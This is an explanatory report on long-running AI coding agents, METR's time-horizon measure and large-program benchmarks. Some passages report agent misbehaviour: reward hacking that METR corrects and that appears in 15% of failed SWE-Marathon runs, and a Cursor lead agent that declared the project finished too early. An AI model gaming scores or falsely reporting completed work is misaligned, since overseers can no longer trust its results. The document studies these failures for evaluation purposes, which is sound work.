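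Yan and colleagues enforce the separation through permissions. Only the developer agent can change the code. The tester gets a frozen copy, so it cannot fix a fault instead of reporting it, and the code cannot change during a test. A requirement counts as met only if the tester has records of that copy behaving correctly. Missing evidence counts as a gap, and the developer's statement that a feature is finished does not count as evidence. The planner, the developer and the tester all use the same model.

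Yan and colleagues tested this arrangement with three pairs of harness and model on GameCraft-Bench, ProgramBench (where agents rebuild existing programs) and FrontierSWE (a set of large engineering and research problems). They report an average relative gain of 52.25% after three rounds, based on nine results that range from 10% to 83%. The three FrontierSWE results are among the largest, but they measure gains in win rate against other versions in the same experiment. On ProgramBench, the share of hidden tests passed rose from 60.4% to 66.5% for Codex and from 35.8% to 52.7% for the weakest pair.

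The baseline had only one pass at each task, which also inflates the gains. On GameCraft-Bench, the full system scored about 22 points more than Codex alone. Codex gained about 9 points just from being told twice to continue, so the other 13 points are a fairer estimate of what the system added. Extra tokens alone don't explain those 13 points, because the system scored 64.84 after two rounds and 5.67 million tokens, which is higher than Codex scored after three passes and 6.33 million. No experiment replaced the separate tester with the developer's own tests, so it is unclear how much of the 13 points came from independent checking.

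### A compiler, a browser and a game

Companies and laboratories have also used such harnesses for much larger projects. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The team had no leader. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the project and merged the result. When an agent finished, a simple loop started a new session, which read the progress files and picked another task.

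The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites that Carlini tried. But it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimisation turned off, and it cannot yet replace a real compiler. By the end, new features and fixes often broke something that had worked, and Carlini could not stop this from happening.

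No person supervised the agents as they wrote the code, but Carlini worked a lot on the agents' environment, mostly on tests. Carlini collected compiler test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. The agents would spend hours running tests if left alone, so Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. When the agents began to break old features, Carlini added automatic checks that blocked such changes. Decades of work have produced good tests for C compilers, but a small company's note-taking app has nothing comparable.

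Cursor's web browser project used many more agents and much less checking. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents that wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. A developer on the project told Willison that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Lin reports that the agents made 10 million tool calls in total and up to about 1,000 sets of changes an hour. The experiment used trillions of tokens, but Lin doesn't give the cost in dollars.

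The browser could display web pages, but Cursor never intended anyone to use it as their browser. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). The structure of an early version could not be extended into a full browser. The agents also used outside libraries for parts that Cursor wanted them to write, because the instructions did not rule this out clearly enough. Cursor's staff did not intervene during a run, but they rewrote the instructions between runs to correct such problems.

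Yan and colleagues used their system to build a first-person shooter game, with GPT-5.6-Sol as the model. The specification called for a five-minute mission in which the player captures two positions, fights 18 enemies and defuses a bomb. The run took several days and 70 rounds, and people stepped in only to restore network or model access. The game is playable and has a story, sound and animation.

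The game's records also show how progress slowed. The tester logged 81 faults, of which 65 were closed and 16 were still open at round 70. It reopened 17 faults after later changes broke things it had already checked. For the first 27 rounds, new features produced faults faster than the agents could fix them, and the backlog started to shrink only in the last stage. The records at least gave the planner a reason to return to these faults, since the latest code alone would not have shown that a broken feature used to work.

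Each of these projects is a single demonstration that its developers chose, and none had a comparison group. They show that agents can keep producing useful code for days or weeks, but all three ended with known faults. Cursor also had agents convert its own product from one web framework to another. The conversion took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines and passed Cursor's automatic tests, but Lin says it still needed careful review.

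### When more agents get in each other's way

Adding more agents does not always get more done. Cursor's first team consisted of equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents often held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three would have without the waiting.

Replacing the locks removed much of the waiting but exposed a worse problem. The agents chose small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, and none took responsibility for making the browser work as a whole. The project could keep changing for a long time without improving. The same models made progress on hard problems once Cursor put particular agents in charge of them, so the problem seems to have been how Cursor organised the team.

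Cursor needed several attempts to find a better arrangement. It first added a planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge that decided whether another round was necessary. This solved most of the coordination problems, but the other agents had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor then dropped the judge and gave the planning to the lead agent, which also had to assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the work was finished. The lead agent began to stop at random, do the workers' tasks itself and declare the project complete too early. Lin blames the number of duties, though the lack of a judge may have contributed to the early endings.

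In the final version of Cursor's system, one planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to another planner, which takes full responsibility for that part. Workers do not communicate with each other. Each does one task on its own copy of the code and sends back a note of what it did, including any concerns or departures from the plan. This hierarchy is more rigid than Cursor's original design, but it has fewer shared steps where agents can block one another.

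Carlini's team of equals worked well while it had hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could choose a different one. It stalled when the agents tried to compile the core of Linux, which is one large job. All 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of most of the files with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve those remaining files. This let the agents look for different faults at the same time.

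It is also unclear how strictly a large team of agents should check each change. Carlini blocked changes that broke existing features. When Cursor required every change to be correct, a single typo could hold up hundreds of agents, and many of them abandoned their own tasks to fix it. Cursor then let agents submit code with small errors, which other agents usually fixed soon afterwards. Lin concedes that this approach needs a final clean-up before release. The latest version may also be broken at any given moment, so a user cannot judge progress just by opening it.

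Zou and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons between a team and a single agent. Besides StateHarness, they tested LongHorizon-Harness, in which a manager assigns work to a series of new sessions and an auditor checks the results. On the five Terminal-Bench tasks, it earned a mean reward of 0.525, compared with 0.427 for Claude Code alone. On ChainSWE, it did worse than Claude Code alone, fixing 32.5% of the bugs instead of 35.1% and breaking 47 working tests instead of 16. It also took more than seven times as long. This may be because the bugs in a chain are related and a new session can lose what the agent learned from fixing the previous one, but Zou and colleagues did not test that explanation.

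### Whether better models still need all this

Each part of a harness compensates for a weakness in the model, and the next model may not need it. Anthropic added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early. Opus 4.5 no longer did this in the same harness, and *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight". Prabaker and Wilson date the change to Opus 4.6 instead. In either case, each new session still used time and tokens to read notes that the model no longer needed.

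With Opus 4.6, Anthropic could remove more of the harness. The builder no longer needed to work on one feature at a time and could work coherently for over two hours. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes a similar shift outside coding. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Opus 4.6 answered 45.3% of questions correctly when it received everything its tools returned, and 61.6% when it could write code to filter those results.

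But some parts of the harness are still useful with a stronger model. When Anthropic's engineer first tried to simplify the harness radically, the results got worse, and it was unclear which missing part was responsible. Removing one part at a time worked better. Without the planner, the builder started coding immediately and produced an app with fewer features. The evaluator was a waste of money on work that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, but it still found faults in harder parts of the same project.

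Stronger models did not always gain less in Yan and colleagues' results. On ProgramBench, Codex with GPT-5.5 started with the highest score and gained 6 points, while the weakest pair gained 17. On GameCraft-Bench, however, the strongest and weakest pairs both gained about 22 points. Even GPT-5.5 had a lot of room to improve on those games, so the difficulty of the task probably matters as much as the strength of the model.

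Anthropic tested its simplified harness by asking for a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator now reviewed the app only after the builder had finished, then sent back a list of faults to fix. It found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, in its second review, that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound. Claude cannot hear, so the evaluator could check the controls but not the quality of the music, which listeners thought was poor.

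## Measuring task length in human working time

METR's time horizon measures the length of a task in human working time. An agent's running time, such as the about four hours Anthropic's agents took to build the music program or the two weeks Carlini's agents took to write the compiler, is a poor guide to how hard the work was.

The graph of these horizons since 2019 is one of the best-known charts of AI progress. It is evidence of how quickly models are improving at certain kinds of software task. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, which is a broader claim than the measurements support.

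### Timing people and testing models

METR started in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It wrote 66 of them itself, to cover single steps that take a person less than a minute. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection with tasks of up to about 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of research problems that each take an expert about eight hours. These are some of the tasks:

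| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trades about 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip |

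To get the human times, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5.

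A model then attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for reward hacking, which is getting a good score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. They correct the scores where they find it.

### Turning passes and failures into a horizon

METR fits a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length:

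**p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))**

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h and β describe the model. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the input to σ is 0 and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

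METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how METR weights similar tasks and estimates uncertainty. Some tasks are closely related, such as making crosswords of different sizes, so METR gives each task a weight of 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of tasks in its group. A group of nine similar tasks therefore counts as three. To estimate uncertainty, METR draws many random samples of task groups, tasks and runs, and fits a new curve to each. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

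GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. These two values are enough to work out β. For p to be 0.8, the part inside σ has to be ln 4, or 1.386, so:

**β = 1.386 ÷ (log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) = 1.386 ÷ 2.454 ≈ 0.57**

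For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes. The part inside σ is then 0.565 × (log₂ 137 − log₂ 480) = −1.02, which gives a chance of success of about 26%. The same calculation works for other lengths:

| Human time | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

The odds of success fall gradually, by about 43% with each doubling of a task's length, so GPT-5 should sometimes complete tasks much longer than its time horizon and sometimes fail much shorter ones.

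A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length often succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. Every run had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and the curve gave the right probabilities. A user whose agent has failed at a job therefore has less reason to expect a second attempt to work than the 50% figure suggests.

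The curve's values for much higher success rates mean little. For GPT-5, the curve reaches 99% at a task length of about half a minute. A METR researcher who worked on the original paper estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99%.

### From one hour to a working week

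In its March 2025 paper, METR tested 13 models released since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at a little under an hour, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons grew at a similar rate but were about a fifth as long. METR calculated that if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

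METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run trend barely changed, but growth since 2023 looked faster:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to 214 minutes, so the measured growth between those models was faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

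The next table shows how the horizons and their intervals grew. All the values come from the new tasks. Those for the first five models predate March 2026, when METR fixed a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by making their curves too shallow. The fix lowered those horizons by up to 20%. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

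| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

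The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task, so the data barely constrain it. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It was the last model METR added using the old tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks, as well as some that call for judgement, where models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a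 doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year.

METR's original chart showed a doubling time of seven months, and the later estimate for models since 2023 is four months. Both articles compare the current rate with the four-month figure but attribute that figure to the original chart. The current rate is about twice as fast as the original one, but only slightly faster than the later estimate.

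If the working week corresponds to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, progress in 2026 was faster than even well-informed people expected. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and the old and new tasks measure the same thing, a 40-hour horizon would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027, at least a year before the earliest date in METR's 2025 forecast.

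### A few tasks can move the result

In 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, argues that investors and researchers were drawing sweeping conclusions from those 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, yet its horizon came out at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the estimate. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training its model for such contests.

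METR accepts much of this. Its researchers regard the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, and the intervals in the table reflect it. Adding more long tasks reduced the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon with the original set and 2.3 times with the expanded set.

But the models soon caught up with the new tasks too. Cotra reports that of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and for Opus 4.6 it had few longer ones.

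The estimate for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on details that should not matter much. About 15% of the tasks are public. When METR left these out, the 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed five RE-Bench tasks. On four of those five, Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

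Failing a few very easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were better than the real ones. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently, and it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

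METR also tried other curves, and the reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A version of the usual formula with the same β for every model was the most accurate at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. These uncertainties make small differences between models meaningless, since a model whose horizon is 20% longer than another's may just have been luckier on a few tasks.

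The doubling time is more reliable, because it is estimated from models whose horizons range from seconds to many hours. Over that range, a 35% error in one model's horizon hardly changes the slope of the trend. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee replaced the usual curve with a much cruder one, and the horizons still grew exponentially.

### Errors in the human times

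The horizon can only be as accurate as the human times it is based on, and METR did not measure all of these. Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29% of the 228 tasks, the time is an expert's estimate, because nobody attempted the task or too few people succeeded. The share is much higher among tasks of eight hours or more, which now matter most. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks.

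The expert estimates are rough. Where METR also had measured times, it found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task that METR lists at 16 hours could easily take a person five hours or 50. Even measured times vary a lot, with about 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of three.

Errors like these probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Suppose a hundred tasks all take about eight hours, and experts guess too high on some and too low on others. The tasks with the longest estimates will mostly be ones the experts overestimated. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to times without noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR has little confidence in its exact size and cannot rule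 out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

Ignoring failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR's calculation leaves the attempt out. In one set of 558 attempts, only 286 succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had excluded them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

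None of ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%. This makes sense, since many errors affect every horizon alike. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

The growth rate is wrong only if the error changes with the length of the task. If METR overestimates the time people need for long tasks but not short ones, the newest models' horizons are too high and the older ones are about right, so progress looks faster than it is. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, raised this possibility about the acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a similar problem, that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data cannot settle whether it did. Faisal reports that the human times for tasks in the November 2026 update are also mostly estimates, so the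 worry remains.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

A straight line on METR's chart means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The chart cannot show whether the models also become twice as capable with each doubling.

Suppose a test has ten tasks that take about one hour, ten that take two, ten that take four, and so on. A model that can solve everything up to one hour has to solve ten more tasks to double its horizon to two hours, and another ten to double it again. If each new model solves ten more tasks than the last, scores rise steadily while horizons grow exponentially. METR's tasks are spread out roughly this way, and the METR employee who replied to the essay gave this spread as the main reason for the exponential trend.

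Another commenter noted that the raw scores of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about 66%, 70% and 75%, while Opus 4.5's time horizon was about three times as long as o3's. Both ways of presenting the results are valid. Human time is easier to interpret than a percentage on an arbitrary set of tasks, but only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by letting the data determine the relationship instead. Their curves predicted the results of tasks left out of the fit better than METR's approach did on all 12 measures they tried. Longer tasks were harder for models overall, but difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes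 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This mainly affects older models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and the scores followed almost the same line as METR's chart. But they warn that there is no reason for difficulty to keep rising with task length in the same way for longer tasks. Difficulty might level off again somewhere between 30 hours and several weeks, and a jump in the horizon would then reflect a smaller gain in ability than it seems to.

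### Whose hours, and which kind of work

METR times people who have never seen the project before. This makes the comparison fair, since the agent hasn't seen it either, but most professional programmers know their own code. When METR compared the two groups on some of its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the maintainers did. If the same ratio applied to all of METR's tasks, GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes of a maintainer's work.

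The horizons did match the agents' success on these issues when METR used the contractors' times. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The developer of the note-taking app could perhaps add offline sync in a day, but an outside programmer might need a week, and the week is the relevant length.

METR rated its longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a situation that changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as quickly as on the tidy ones, so messiness seems to have shortened the horizons without slowing their growth. But even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, and much engineering work has no automatic score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on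 real work are far shorter.

Horizons can be very different in other fields. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. On one set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a model's success and the price of a job, which should roughly track the hours involved. METR's researcher could not explain that result.

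Training may widen the gap between models' performance on METR's tasks and on other work. HCAST's designers published a description of every task, so an AI company that wanted a longer time horizon could produce or buy training tasks on the same topics. *How to game the METR plot* argues that companies already train heavily on cybersecurity and machine learning for their own reasons, and that METR's tasks happen to cover the same skills. It doesn't accuse them of targeting the benchmark on purpose.

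METR keeps most of its tasks private, which stops models from memorising the answers but not from practising on similar problems. The METR researcher concedes this, since a developer can train a model on any task that a program can score. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to create tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard. Practising on similar problems raised Kimi's scores in Mehta and colleagues' experiment, but all of those tests also used automatic scoring.

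### What a horizon does not mean

A user cannot safely hand over every job that is shorter than a model's 12-hour horizon. Opus 4.6's curve falls to 80% at about 70 minutes, which implies that the agent will fail one in five runs on tasks of that length. METR suspects that this is too pessimistic, and other reasonable curves put the 80% horizon up to twice as high. Even so, a developer would not accept a one in five chance of failure in code that could delete users' notes. The METR researcher estimates that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to detect.

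Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out. Calculating the time saved would also require knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and writing code themselves, which a horizon does not measure.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent could do a programmer's job for a day, either. METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. The difference between test tasks and real work grows as horizons get longer, because people rarely work alone for weeks. At the beginning of 2026, none of METR's tasks let the agent ask a person a question, such as how offline sync should handle conflicting edits.

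## Tests that ask for a whole program or a large change

METR's task set had too few jobs longer than a day or two to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. Another approach is to give an agent one job that would take a person weeks and see whether it finishes. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026, tests agents this way by having them rebuild existing programs.

Other groups have built tests of similar size, and the results differ widely. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56% on MirrorCode and 0% on ProgramBench, although the two tests set almost the same kind of task. To interpret either number, a reader has to know what the agent could see while it worked, how long it kept going and what counted as success.

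### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

MirrorCode's 25 target programs all run from the command line and include Unix utilities, interpreters and encryption tools. Epoch AI gives the agent a copy of the program that it can run but not read, along with documentation and some example tests. The agent has no internet access. It can run the program on an input, such as an empty file, to see what the program does.

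The agent then designs and writes its own version in a language that the task specifies. It can run the example tests any number of times and see which ones fail. The final score comes from hundreds or thousands of tests per program, of which an average of 34% are hidden from the agent. To pass a test, the new program must print exactly the same text as the original. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

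Claude Opus 4.7's best versions of gotree failed only one of 2,001 tests, which checked an edge case in a rarely used command that edits dates. The scoring rule is so strict that it counts this as a failure, though Epoch AI considers the rebuilt program nearly perfect.

Epoch AI estimated that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours, while the longest of METR's older tasks took about 30 hours. But a near-success on one program does not show that a model has a time horizon of several weeks. The agent also had an unusually good specification, because it could consult the original program on almost any detail of what the new one should do. The developer of the note-taking app would have such a specification only if a finished app with offline sync already existed and the goal was to copy it exactly.

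MirrorCode's 19-day run was an attempt at one of the largest programs and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the large programs at launch, so this run apparently did not produce a complete solution.

In the launch results, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%, GPT-5.5 scored 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. All the models could reliably rebuild small programs, such as one that generates unique identifiers. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, so a person trying one of these programs might well think it was finished.

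Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses a harder selection that leaves out the small programs. Agents rebuild each of the other 15 programs in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. They get three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The launch scores include the small programs, so they are not comparable with leaderboard scores. They also predate several models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1.

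### Twenty-hour problems and complete products

FrontierSWE, made by the company Proximal, covers a wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the September 2026 version has 34 tasks, each with a 20-hour limit. In one, the agent rewrites the version-control program Git in the language Zig. In others, it decodes speech from brain recordings or trains a model to forecast the weather. Each model attempts every task five times.

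A weather model can always be more accurate, so it has no obvious finishing point. FrontierSWE therefore scores each run from 0 to 100% and averages the results. AnotherWrapper's *FrontierSWE v2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in first place on 1 September, both at 57%. These figures are average scores, not the share of tasks completed, so a model could get 57% without completing any task.

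*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, such as writing a C compiler, moving the server-management system Kubernetes to another language and building a working copy of the chat service Slack. Its designers think each task would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. Agents get between two and ten hours.

The Slack task checks more than a program's output. First, 143 automatic tests check, among other things, whether the service recovers from a crash. A second agent then uses the app through its screen, as a person would, and grades it. The lower of the two scores counts, so a service that handles every message correctly still fails if its interface is broken. The second agent can make mistakes, but it can also find faults that a test of the server would miss.

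Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five runs on each task, and each combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its runs. The retrained Kimi in Mehta and colleagues' experiment later solved five of the 20 tasks, in the same range as the best of those combinations. With so few tasks, solving one more raises a score by five percentage points. A larger test would be expensive, since a single run can cost hundreds of dollars.

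Desai and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to sort 526 failed runs by cause. In 42% of them the agent submitted code that did not work, and in 31% it ran out of time. Another 15% involved reward hacking, and most of the rest ended too early. All but two of the runs also showed signs that the agent had not checked its work adequately. This figure is less informative than it seems, because almost any failed run contains a fault that another test would have caught.

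### How the other tests compare

Five more tests set jobs of this kind, though some of the jobs are smaller:

- **RoadmapBench.** Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoadmapBench*, start the agent with an old release of a real project and ask it to add the features of the next one. The original developers changed a median of about 3,700 lines across 51 files.
- **NL2Repo-Bench.** In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), the agent writes a complete Python library from a single document.
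- **ProgramBench.** Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, have agents rebuild programs from a running copy, as MirrorCode does. The programs include the media converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite.
- **DeepSWE.** Its designers wrote new feature requests for existing projects, and Epoch AI publishes the results.
- **E2E-SWE.** Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, have agents build a project from a detailed specification.

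The table gives a strong published result for each test. Some of these results are months old, and newer models may have passed them.

| Test | Tasks | Time allowed | Main score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadmapBench | 115 | 2 hours | Share of tasks with every part complete | 39.1% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | Depends on the harness | Average share of tests passed | 55.9% (Qwen3.8-Max, November 2026) |
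| ProgramBench | 200 | 6 hours or 1,000 steps | Share of tasks with every test passed | 0% (all nine models, May 2026) |
| DeepSWE | Feature requests | Median run about 48 minutes in one study | Share of single runs that pass | 43.4% (Kimi K2.7 Code after extra training) |
| E2E-SWE | 186 | 4 hours | Share of tasks with every test passed | 67.7% (Claude Opus 5, October 2026) |

### Why the scores disagree

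Opus 4.7 scored 0% on ProgramBench and 56% on MirrorCode. The scoring rule does not explain the gap, because both benchmarks require a perfect match on every test. ProgramBench includes some very large programs, but its median program has about 8,600 lines, roughly half as many as gotree, and Opus 4.7 could not fully rebuild even the small ones.

The amount of work the agents did differed much more. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task and $251 on gotree. A likely reason is that MirrorCode lets agents run some of the real tests as they work, so they can see when their program still fails. A ProgramBench agent has to write its own tests and decide when it has done enough. No one has run ProgramBench with visible tests to check this explanation, but it fits the earlier finding that GPT-5.6 Luna solved twice as many DeepSWE tasks when it could try again with a full report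 of its failures. The time limit does not explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues' agents handed in their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs.

**Partial credit** can make the same work look much better. Xu and colleagues divide each upgrade into parts, usually about five, and give each part a weight for its complexity. They calculate two scores from the same runs. One is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every part. The other gives credit for each part:

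**completion score = total weight of the parts completed ÷ total weight of all parts**

Opus 4.7 fully completed 39.1% of the upgrades, but its average completion score was 0.692. If each upgrade had five equal parts and the model had an independent 69.2% chance of completing each part, it would complete all five only about 16% of the time (0.692⁵). The actual rate is much higher because the model completed some upgrades and got others mostly wrong. The choice of score can also change which model looks better. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully completed more upgrades than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (20.9% against 18.3%) but had a lower average completion score (0.439 against 0.486).

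Ding and colleagues reject partial credit because the score depends on how the test's author happened to divide up the behaviour. Suppose a test suite for offline sync has 20 tests for saving notes and one for merging conflicting edits. An app that saves notes correctly but loses a user's work in every conflict would still score 95%. But all-or-nothing scoring treats that app and the near-perfect copy of gotree the same. Partial credit is more useful if a developer plans to finish the job, and all-or-nothing scoring is more useful if nobody will look at the code again.

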